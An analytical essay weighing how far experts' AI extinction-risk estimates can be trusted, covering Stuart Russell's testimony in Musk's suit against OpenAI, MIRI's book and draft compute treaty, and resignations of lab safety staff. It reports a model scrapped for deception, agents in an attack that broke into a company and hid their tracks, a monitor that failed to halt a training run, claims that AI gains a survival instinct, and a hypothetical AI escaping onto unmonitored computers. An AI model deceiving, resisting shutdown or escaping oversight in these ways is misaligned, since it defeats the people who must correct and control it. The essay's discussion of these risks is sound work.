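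That last remark is the nearest he comes to an estimate. Multiplying one in 100 million by a hundred thousand gives one in a thousand, as does multiplying one in a billion by a million. Taken literally, the remark implies a risk of about 0.1 percent a year, or 1 percent over a decade, which is at least ten times lower than the figures OpenAI's lawyer attributed to him. He was probably rounding for effect, so 0.1 percent doesn't belong on the list of experts' estimates. But the remark shows that his case doesn't depend much on a high number.

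Bengio argued that even a 1 percent chance is unacceptable, but he did not say how low the risk should be. Russell sets the limit at 1 in 100 million per year. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected death toll of 80 people a year, well below that of many ordinary technologies. Even LeCun, who dismisses the danger, puts the risk at 0.01 percent at most. Spread evenly over a century, a risk of 0.01 percent is one in a million per year, a hundred times Russell's limit.

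Russell's argument depends mostly on who bears the burden of proof. He thinks developers should have to show that AI almost certainly won't kill everyone, so he doesn't need to show that it probably will. Nuclear engineers can make such a case by working out how pumps, valves and backup generators fail and how often, but AI developers don't understand their systems well enough to list the ways they could fail. In practice, this requirement would forbid developers to build more powerful systems until they understood them much better.

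Someone could accept all of this and still reject the rule. Like Bengio's standard, it leaves out the benefits of AI and the risk of losing the lead to someone less careful. The nuclear comparison also supports Russell less than he suggests, because nuclear regulators know what a meltdown is and have seen several. Part of the disagreement about superintelligence is whether the accident can happen at all, and a critic who thinks it can't will see no reason to demand proof.

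### Russell as a paid witness against OpenAI

Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015, sued the company and Altman for turning a charity into a business. Russell testified for Musk as a paid expert. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*, put his fee at $5,000 an hour. AIChief's *We now have a very boring expert witness testifying to AI risks*, a repost of a live blog from The Verge, gave $4,000 an hour for the first 40 hours ($160,000 in total) and $1,500 an hour after that.

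OpenAI filed a motion to keep Russell out of the court case, calling him a "prominent AI doomer" who had "made a career giving public lectures warning that AI might kill off humanity", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that Tyler Johnston founded, pointed out that Altman had signed the same 2023 statement about extinction as Russell.

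The motion counts against the idea that talk of extinction always helps AI companies, because OpenAI evidently thought such talk would hurt it in front of a jury. But a company could want customers and investors to hear about dangerous power and still want jurors not to, and its lawyers' job was to win the case.

In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (March 25, 2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found Russell qualified and allowed three of his opinions: that AI is a transformative technology, that it carries substantial risks without more progress in understanding and controlling it, and that companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue human-level AI despite those risks. She excluded his fourth opinion, that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody addressed them adequately. Musk's side had confirmed that Russell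 "does not adopt" the probabilities of human extinction "as his own opinion", and an expert may not simply pass on what others have said. She also thought these unsupported figures would prejudice the jury.

The judge did not rule that the danger was imaginary, and courts apply stricter rules of evidence than readers need to. But her objection is a good reason not to count Russell as another source of a high estimate, because citing Hinton, Bengio and Amodei adds no new number to theirs.

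On April 30 the judge repeated that Russell could not discuss "extinction" or "catastrophe", according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. On May 4, Russell testified about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and psychosis among chatbot users. He also said that the first company to develop human-level AI would gain a large and growing advantage, which encourages companies to race. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) judged that he had given Musk's side its clearest technical warning but had not answered the central legal question. The jury rejected Musk's claims two weeks later, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

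The fee gave Russell a financial reason to criticize OpenAI, and the man paying it owned a rival, xAI. Anyone who discounts warnings from people with money at stake should discount this testimony too, but not *Human Compatible*, which he published seven years earlier, or the 2014 article. A critic could fairly complain that Russell lent his reputation to one AI company's owner in a legal dispute with another company, but the opinions he gave in court were milder than those he had been giving without pay.

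### Criticism of the labs since the trial

In the fall of 2026, OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive. "I think it’s about time," Russell told The Information, in *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. As the title suggests, he had come to doubt that anyone could solve the alignment problem. But he still supported his own remedy, telling the Estonian broadcaster ERR in November that developers should design AI systems to remain uncertain about their goals, and to put humanity's interests above a single user's when they lack information.

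In the same interview, which Daily Baltic covered in *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he accused developers of long neglecting ethical questions in order to make useful programs. He also attacked open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He said that within a year they could be as dangerous as handing weapons to billions of people, because users could remove the safeguards and get help making biological weapons. He suggested building an unremovable security lock into chips.

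Russell's proposed restrictions on open-weight models are the part of his testimony that best fits the regulatory-capture story. Whatever his reasons for proposing them, they would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from cheap competitors. His limit of 1 in 100 million would have the opposite effect, because no company, however rich, can currently prove that its systems meet it.

Later that month Russell told a summit in New Delhi that AI systems trained on human data are acquiring a survival instinct, which would give them a reason to act first against people who threatened them. Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026) reported the speech. In 2016 he and his colleagues had written that a machine's incentive to preserve itself was "not caused by a built-in instinct" but followed from having any objective at all. The two explanations are compatible,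 and Bengio also uses both. But the newer one is a claim about how language models learn, which experiments could support or refute. The off-switch game has little bearing on it, because a model that had learned a drive to survive by imitating people might resist being switched off no matter how unsure it was about what they wanted.

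## MIRI's opposition to the frontier labs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, goes further than Hinton, Bengio and Russell, who want governments to restrain the AI companies. MIRI wants governments to stop the companies from building more powerful systems, so it is hard to portray it as speaking for the industry. But its warnings can't be used to rebut the charge of groupthink, because MIRI helped to create the rationalist community, and much of what rationalists believe about AI comes from its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky.

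Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By MIRI's own account, its original goal was to speed up progress toward AI smarter than people. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists an essay, "The Plan to Singularity," that Yudkowsky published in January 2000. By 2003 he had realized that such an AI wouldn't necessarily share human values, and the institute turned to the problem of making sure it did, which researchers now call alignment.

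Starting in 2006, Yudkowsky wrote the blog posts that led to LessWrong, and in the same years the institute organized an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. The institute took the name MIRI in 2013 and spent the next few years on the mathematics of alignment, including the off-switch problem that Russell's group also studied. In 2020 its leaders became pessimistic about whether MIRI or anyone else would solve alignment in time. MIRI now devotes much of its effort to warning the public and governments.

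Yudkowsky can't have adopted his fear from the rationalists, whose community did not yet exist in 2003, and the fear led him to give up a hopeful plan. His view is therefore better evidence than the groupthink charge suggests, but it is still only one person's view. Agreement from people who learned the argument from him adds to that evidence only if they would have noticed a mistake. Nate Soares, who left Google for MIRI in 2014 and is now its president, joined an institute that already held the view.

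### The argument of the book

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *IABIED Book Review* quotes its thesis that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die.

Soares and Yudkowsky's argument starts from how companies make AI. Engineers adjust a modern system's billions of weights until its answers score well, rather than writing down its goals, and nobody can read the finished weights and say what the system is trying to achieve. A Future of Life Institute podcast, *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction* (2025), summarizes Soares's view as "grown not crafted". Soares and Yudkowsky think such a system will probably end up wanting something other than what its trainers intended. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares compared this to the human taste for sugar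 and fat, which led our ancestors to eat healthily until people invented Oreos and Doritos. Similarly, an AI that is helpful now may be pursuing something that coincides with being helpful only while its options are limited.

Evolution is an imperfect comparison for AI training, because developers inspect their models and retrain the ones they dislike, and evolution has no such step. One complaint in a LessWrong discussion, *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, is that Yudkowsky and Soares mostly fail to address such differences. A stronger objection comes from experience with existing AI. Matthew Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), of the AI company Mechanize, point out in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that millions of people use these systems every day, in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply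 that language models are "noisy sources of evidence", because companies train them to imitate people and to be a friendly product, so a chatbot would sound friendly whatever its goals were.

This reply is reasonable about what chatbots say, but good behavior must still count as some evidence against Soares's theory. Soares has said that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gave him hope because it showed parts of his argument in public. If such incidents make his theory more likely, then months without one must make it less likely, though perhaps only slightly. The attack came eight months after Barnett and his co-authors were writing and strengthened the evidence for Soares's theory, but agents that break into a company and hide their tracks are still a long way from wanting everyone dead.

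MIRI also argues that an AI pursuing most goals would not preserve humanity, because keeping humans alive and happy is rarely the most efficient way to achieve anything else. Critics reply that an AI trained on human writing might care about people at least a little, and that a superintelligence with the resources of the whole universe could spare a billionth of them for humanity with almost no loss to its other goals. Soares answers in *But why would the AI kill us?* that making an AI care even a tiny bit is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem".

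*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the book's website, explains why. A small preference for "free people getting what they want" would get mixed up with the AI's other preferences, and it could mean many things. The AI might keep people apart so that they can't hurt each other, hold them forever to the values of the 2020s, or decide that nematodes are people too and build a paradise for them. These examples make a good case that caring slightly isn't enough for a good future. But people survive in several of them, so although the authors say they don't expect even that much, this part of their argument supports a permanent catastrophe better than it supports the extinction in the book's title.

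Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that a superintelligence would win any conflict. Soares compares it to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, where he would be sure of losing but unsure which piece would deliver checkmate. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) at MIRI note that AI took about a year to go from never beating the weakest Go professionals to never losing to the strongest. Lawfare's review of the book considers it an open question whether a hostile AI would overthrow humanity. Board games can't settle this, because both players start with equal forces. Carlsen would probably lose to a decent amateur if he had to play without his queen and rooks, and an escaped AI would start with no army, factories or power stations. Yudkowsky and Soares respond in the book with a story in which an AI copies itself onto unmonitored computers and eventually releases a virus.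 The story shows one way an AI might overcome a weak start, but not how likely it is to work.

The last part of the case is that developers get no second attempt. Engineers normally learn from failures, but if the first misaligned superintelligence kills everyone, nobody will be left to fix the design. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research and used to work at MIRI, recommends most of the book but thinks it leaves out critical counterarguments. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that he expects the world to change in important ways before anyone builds superintelligence. For instance, developers may have years of practice on weaker systems and be able to use them as assistants.

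The philosopher Will MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, made the same point in his answer to Bensinger's *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI holds that present safety work is insufficient, though not irrelevant, because a superintelligence will differ too much from any system that people can safely test. MacAskill didn't think MIRI had made the case, and asked how anyone could be so confident when future work might include help from advanced AI and extra time gained by keeping it under control. Neither side has much evidence, because the answer depends on how suddenly AI improves as it approaches superintelligence. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI does all AI research, it will make three to five years of progress in one year. He gives a much larger jump a 10 to 20 percent chance.

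All four claims have to be true for the conclusion to follow. If a reader gives each one a 90 percent chance, assuming the previous ones hold, the conclusion has a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. Getting to 95 percent requires nearly 99 percent confidence in every claim. Bensinger makes a similar point against the optimists, who also need several things to go right. He finds it hard to see how anyone could be more than 90 percent sure that all of them will. MacAskill replied that the book does not argue for a 10 percent chance of ruin. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that the argument justifies worry but not near-certainty.

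### How sure Yudkowsky and Soares are

In *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times reporter recalled Yudkowsky telling him at their first meeting that AI had a 99.5 percent chance of killing him. The article's opening gives no time span or condition for this estimate. In August 2025, Soares told The Times that the probability of extinction was "at least 95%" if current trends continue, according to *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025). Soares was less precise in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (September 2026), which calls everyone's death "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current methods.

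Asked on a podcast in October whether there was more than a 50 percent chance that humans wouldn't be around in ten years, Soares answered, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade" (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*). This is a different kind of estimate from his 95 percent figure because it has a deadline and allows for the possibility that governments halt the race. If Soares still thinks a superintelligence built on the current path has a 95 percent chance of killing everyone, he must also think there is at least a 53 percent chance (0.50/0.95) that someone will build one within the decade.

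Yudkowsky dislikes such estimates, though he has given one of the most extreme. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he objects that an estimate should depend on what people do about the danger, and that people may give the same number for completely different reasons. He would rather ask each person what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, which defends the book, similarly says that the book's thesis is only that everyone would die, not that readers should be more than 90 percent sure of this. The distinction is fair, but a prediction without a probability gives readers little idea how much to doubt it.

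Yudkowsky's record is a further reason for doubt. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. Still, by Goldman's test of past performance, a failed forecast of extinction should lower a reader's confidence in the same person's next one.

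For about ten years, Soares hasn't paid into the retirement account he opened at Google, because he doesn't expect to need it. This is better evidence of his sincerity than of his judgment.

### What a halt would involve

In November 2025 MIRI published a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China begin it and that other countries join later. Its central rule limits the computing power that anyone may use to train AI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the limits in floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs:

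- Above 10²² operations, inspectors would monitor the training.
- Above 10²³, further training of an existing model would be illegal.
- Above 10²⁴, all training would be illegal, apart from special exceptions such as narrow medical systems.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move the hardware to a monitored site. According to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related version on the book's website, an H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second. Sixteen of them running at full speed would therefore need about two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations, so a secret training run on unmonitored hardware would be impractically slow.

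Better algorithms could make such a run more dangerous, so MIRI would also restrict research into more efficient training and faster AI chips. Countries that suspected cheating could demand an inspection at short notice. If a country or company seemed to be trying to build a superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, attack the facility. Soares defended such attacks in October, saying he could imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centers if they were trying to build superintelligence "and have a real chance of doing so". Asked what he would do with unlimited money, he said he would buy the supply chain for AI chips and stop selling them.

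### Whether a halt would serve the labs

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and about thirty models had passed that level by 2025. MIRI's limit is a tenth of that. OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling existing products that inspectors considered safe, but they couldn't legally train successors, or even another model with as much computation as GPT-4. The investors who bought Anthropic's shares in November would own part of a company that could no longer improve its main product.

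MIRI's proposal would destroy most of what the labs are selling to investors, so MIRI can't be trying to advertise the labs' products. At most, the labs could profit from MIRI's warnings without MIRI intending it.

The claim that warnings about extinction distract from AI's present harms is better supported. Soares says he is "not really an AI job apocalypse guy", and *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the book's website, rejects advice to talk about lost jobs or data centers' water use instead. It considers those issues secondary and campaigning on them dishonest. So MIRI does ask people to look past AI's present harms. Yet its treaty would do more to limit data centers than most of the measures that critics of those harms propose. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes how the audience at a book talk laughed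 when Wennerberg asked Paris Marx why people who fear extinction and people who protest against data centers seem so disconnected.

The regulatory-capture story doesn't fit MIRI's proposal well, because no company could use lawyers or a license to get around the limit, and the limit would affect the largest companies first. The treaty might still protect OpenAI and Anthropic from new competitors, since they would keep models trained with far more computing power than any newcomer could legally use. They seem unlikely to want this protection if it meant never training a better model, but a company that had fallen behind or run out of money might.

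A critic could reply that no government will adopt a halt, so demanding one does the labs no harm and may take attention away from rules that governments would adopt. In the July version of their treaty paper, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) admit that "there does not yet exist the political will" for such an agreement. MacAskill has seen the idea of a halt put off a potential donor. He once tried to get AI safety funding from someone who could have doubled the money going into the field, but that person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development and considered that a dumb idea.

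This is the best case for saying that MIRI's campaign helps the companies, but it concerns only the campaign's effects and gives no reason to think that MIRI warns about extinction in order to help them. MIRI has depended on donations, including more than $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. A book's authors also benefit when it sells well. These interests are reasons to exaggerate the danger, but they aren't the interests of AI companies.

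### MIRI's part in creating the labs

MIRI helped to create the industry it now wants to halt. By the usual account, DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met the investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit in 2010, and his money helped to start the company. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate human-level AI, by interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind to get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

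Both accounts depend on what the people involved said years later, and Altman may have been partly teasing a critic, so they are better evidence that Yudkowsky had some influence than of how much he had. MIRI's own history mentions the Summit but neither company. The influence on staff is easier to see, since Hubinger worked at MIRI before Anthropic hired him and Amodei took part in MIRI's strategy conversation in 2013.

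A person can help bring a company into existence without serving its interests. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard helped persuade the American government to start work on an atomic bomb. In July 1945 he organized a petition against dropping it on Japan without giving Japan a chance to surrender, and nobody concludes that he wrote the petition to benefit the bomb's makers. Yudkowsky's case is similar, except that he seems to have encouraged the labs' founders by accident, while trying to get people to take the danger seriously.

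The order of events also contradicts the idea that the companies invented the warnings. If the usual account is right, the companies got them from Yudkowsky. David Krueger, Bengio's former student, told Canadian members of parliament that it was "demonstrably false" to call extinction a corporate publicity stunt, because the concern is decades old. He also said, according to the openparliament.ca transcript, that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

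But this history supports two of the critics' other claims. If talk about superintelligence persuaded Thiel and Altman that it was possible and worth building, then warnings can work as advertisements, even when the person giving them wants the opposite. And a worried founder or employee of a frontier lab may have got the worry from the same man as a worried rationalist, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

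### Joining the labs or trying to stop them

People who accepted much of Yudkowsky's argument drew opposite conclusions. Some went to work at the labs, reasoning that if somebody was going to build superintelligence, it should be people who understood the danger. Others want governments to stop the labs. The two camps still talk to each other. Coxon contacted Soares a day or two before resigning from Anthropic, and Soares advised him to consider organizing his coworkers instead of quitting, but said afterward that he was "super glad that he ignored my advice."

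Many others would rather reduce the risk through a lot of smaller measures. Alexander's *Book Review* (2025) calls them incrementalists and notes that they and MIRI each think their own message is better public relations. The incrementalists want to stay on good terms with universities, companies and governments, whereas MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested phrases.

MacAskill, who favors an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, puts the risk at 1 to 10 percent. He leans toward thinking that faster AI progress now would be mildly good because society would recognize the danger sooner. Wennerberg reports that Shlegeris, who is more worried, gave a "maybe 20%" chance in November 2026 that within a year misaligned AI would stop people from living normally, whether through death, enslavement, or collateral damage such as a major war. Later that month, wolajacy (2026) argued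 on LessWrong itself, in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, that a pause would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction because humanity might never get another chance to build superintelligence.

Karpf is therefore wrong that these people have all reached the same extreme conclusions. If they simply copied Yudkowsky's estimate, none of them would put the risk at 5 percent, and they would not argue publicly about whether his book is any good. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, for example, is one rationalist's defense of the book against Clara Collier's critical review in the magazine *Asterisk*.

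Conformity could still affect the assumptions they all share. MacAskill is an optimist by the standards of this debate, yet he calls the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important" and says he has no deep disagreement in worldview with the more worried incrementalists. Someone who thinks the whole idea is confused is less likely to join the community or stay in it. So the arguments are mostly between people who already agree that the danger is real, and they provide little evidence about whether anyone would have noticed if it weren't.

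There are also signs of social pressure over the numbers. Yudkowsky complains that a person's p(doom) serves as "some sort of weird astrological sign". Bensinger took MacAskill's review of the book to mean that MacAskill was broadly content with how things were going, which Shlegeris called a "ridiculous straw man". Bensinger explained that he had read MacAskill's phrase "enormously important" mainly as a signal that MacAskill wasn't on the same team as skeptics like LeCun. He conceded that he had been overconfident, so the community can correct such mistakes. But he had first taken a statement about risk as a sign of its author's allegiance, and people who read each other that way have a reason to choose their estimates carefully.

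## Employees who resigned from the labs

Employees of the frontier labs know things that Russell and MIRI can't see, such as how unreleased models behave and what managers say in private. Many also own shares in their employer or expect to, so they can lose far more by speaking freely than Hinton, who was ready to retire anyway.

The five resignations between April 2024 and October 2026 are evidence of the same kind as a medical case series, a set of individual patients' histories with no comparison group. Such evidence can prove that something happens but not how often.

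| Who left | Role and length of service | Extinction estimate | Money given up | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | Governance researcher, about two years | 70% that AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity, no time span | Put about $1.7 million in shares at risk | Founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Head of Safeguards Research, about two years | None given | Unclear | None; hoped to study poetry |
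| Joe Benton, Anthropic, August 2026 | Safety researcher, length unclear | None given | Unclear | METR |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Pretraining researcher, four months, after a longer period at OpenAI | None of his own | All his Anthropic shares | None; said he was leaving the industry |
| David Robinson, OpenAI, by October 2026 | Led transparency work on the safety team, three and a half years | None given | Unclear | Unclear |

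Only Kokotajlo gave a number, so the series adds one high estimate to the list, not five.

### What Kokotajlo and Coxon stood to lose

When Kokotajlo left, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, and anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. He refused. He told The New York Times that the shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI dropped the threat in May 2024, after journalists revealed the terms, so the refusal seems to have cost him little. It was still a statement against interest, because he expected to lose the shares when he refused.

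Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic after four months, when employees had to stay six to keep any of their shares. He would have reached six months in November, when the company held its record share sale. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

He still owns shares in OpenAI, which gives him a financial interest in the industry and a possible motive to damage a rival. But he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving models, which would also hurt OpenAI's shareholders.

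### Why they left

Kokotajlo's complaint was mostly about who held power at OpenAI. He told Fortune (2024) that his doubts began before November 2023, when the board fired and quickly rehired Altman, and three directors who focused on safety lost their seats. He felt that Altman and Brockman had been "consolidating power" since then, though he had no access to what happened behind the scenes. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine. A company can sideline its safety staff whether or not its technology could kill everyone, so this account supports his distrust of OpenAI more than his 70 percent risk estimate.

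Sharma's letter is even weaker evidence. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) calls it cryptic. Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril" and that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions at Anthropic, but he didn't say exactly why he was leaving. He named AI as one of several connected crises. The letter doesn't support listing him among people who predict extinction from AI.

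Benton wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that AI agents smarter than any person might exist within a couple of years and that "Humanity may not survive this transition." He blamed competition, which he said pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck. He asked for independent assessments of the labs, and has a professional interest in the demand for them because his new employer, METR, carries them out.

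Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, not on safety. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected it to happen because "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His resignation is therefore evidence of what he feared and what he had heard colleagues say, but hardly any evidence of misconduct.

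Robinson gave the most specific account. He led the writing of OpenAI's current rules for managing dangerous abilities in its models and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI had succeeded by releasing products, looking for problems and fixing them. This approach, he wrote, "guarantees periodic failures", and those failures grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the passage. He wanted the labs to copy nuclear power stations, where layers of backup stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

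One of Robinson's examples came after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI had already tightened its security. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese-language summary of the essay, a monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training but didn't stop the run, and someone stopped it by hand two and a half hours later. Robinson added that he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft in the air or reactors from melting down.

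OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). In this reply, OpenAI did not dispute that the failures took place.

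### Colleagues who stayed

Coxon insisted that his colleagues' fear of extinction was "not a marketing stunt". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which he also wrote that many executives chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private. If so, the companies were playing down the danger in public, the opposite of what we would expect if they were promoting fear of AI out of self-interest.

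Hubinger answered on X that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He called this his personal view and didn't explain how he reached the number. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) adds that he considered the risk from current models low. His estimate is therefore about systems that nobody has built yet, so his access to today's unreleased models helps him estimate the risk less than it might seem.

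Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, also backed Coxon, in a personal capacity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes him as writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff may worry more because they know more, but people who were already worried founded Anthropic, so its most senior employees would probably be the most worried even if they had learned nothing alarming since. Marks's wording was looser than Hubinger's. Benthall (2026) took the title of *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* from Marks and asked what outcomes could be similarly bad.

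Some support for Coxon's concerns came before he resigned. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. Two days before Coxon quit, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Neither statement gives a probability of extinction, but they make it harder to dismiss Coxon's concerns as personal anxiety.

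Neither company responded immediately to AFP. Anthropic later told CBS that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards, and on September 13 Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) points out that the two agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban, whereas Amodei had written the day before that pacing AI "does not mean halting model training".

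According to paddo, two members of OpenAI's safety staff also wrote, in a personal capacity, that the labs should slow down. OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets. Nolan reports that both companies had taken steps to pause training while they investigated the summer's incidents. But on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. The pauses delayed the companies' work, which suggests that the companies took the incidents seriously, but the pauses didn't end the race that Coxon objected to.

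### Whether Coxon knew enough

The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied to Coxon that he was surprised anyone could be so sure "after six weeks on the job" (quoted in Osterhout, 2026, *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*). Bode (2026) said in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that Coxon and his supporters lacked the experience and credentials to make such claims, and had spoken up only "after years of making a ton of money".

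Coxon says he had been at Anthropic for four months, not six weeks, and had spent about three years at the two labs combined. Four months is long enough to learn what colleagues believe, and Hubinger and Marks confirmed that part of his claim, but it is a short time in which to judge whether Anthropic is acting responsibly. His three years of training models also don't make him an expert on extinction. Robinson and Benton make some of the same criticisms, and Robinson had been at OpenAI longer than most of its staff.

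Bode is right that lab employees earn a lot, but Coxon gave up the shares that were his largest financial incentive to keep quiet. Bode also describes the fear as being that software will gain human-level awareness. Hinton's and Bengio's arguments require only a capable system that pursues the wrong goal, so disproving machine consciousness would not refute them.

### Resigning before a share sale

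In June, Anthropic had filed confidentially for its share offering, and it hoped for a valuation approaching $2 trillion. Benthall noted that talk of extinction had returned just when AI companies were about to sell shares. Skeptics also found that The Wall Street Journal had published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, so he had arranged the publicity in advance. Somebody who gives up money to deliver a warning would want people to hear it, so the planning is little indication of whether Anthropic was involved, and no evidence has emerged that it was.

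The Business Index's *Why an Anthropic Researcher's Exit Could Rattle AI's $2 Trillion Bet* (2026) predicted that the resignation would hurt Anthropic. It brought unwelcome political attention, with Senator Ted Cruz calling the thread "scary as hell", and it could have discouraged recruits and investors. Yet two months later Anthropic raised more money than any company before it, and its shares rose on their first day. Investors may have taken the warning as a sign of how powerful the product was, ignored it, or paid less than they otherwise would have, and a single offering isn't enough to tell which.

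A warning's content probably matters more than its timing. A customer might be impressed to read "Our AI could soon outthink everyone", but not "An alarm went off and nobody stopped the model for two and a half hours". Coxon's posts contain some claims of the first kind, and Anthropic could benefit by agreeing with them. Robinson's essay consists mostly of the second kind, so it would make poor advertising for OpenAI.

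### Where the labs find their safety staff

The groupthink charge is harder to answer, because the labs hired many safety researchers from effective altruist or rationalist circles. Kokotajlo wrote for LessWrong before he joined OpenAI and later wrote "AI 2027" with Alexander and others. Benton, who worked under Hubinger, defends him by saying that Hubinger had spent almost a decade on the problem, "long before there was money to be made". That is a good answer to the industry-interest charge, but Hubinger spent part of that time at MIRI, which connects him to the community whose independence is in doubt.

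Coxon worked on pretraining, which sets him somewhat apart from the safety teams, but he consulted Soares before he resigned. Hamiel (2026) argues in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* that people can acquire these beliefs from the lab where they work. If so, even a recruit with no rationalist friends would soon express them.

Robinson is the best test of this. Josh Marshall, a journalist who distrusts the rationalists, has looked for a witness from outside their community and thinks he may have found one in Robinson. In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, Marshall writes that Robinson came from policy circles and joined OpenAI in 2023 skeptical of both the enthusiasts and the doomsayers. After three years there, Robinson could no longer be sure that the arguments for catastrophic risk were wrong. That is a much weaker claim than Kokotajlo's 70 percent estimate, but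 it went against Robinson's earlier opinion.

Marshall adds that it is hard to work somewhere for three years without absorbing its assumptions, and Robinson's essay does rely on an insider. It quotes Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined the board of its foundation in September. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. Christiano wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, so Robinson's view of the size of the danger comes partly from the circle Marshall distrusts. Robinson's account of the alarm and the delay doesn't depend on Christiano, and outside investigators could check it against OpenAI's records.

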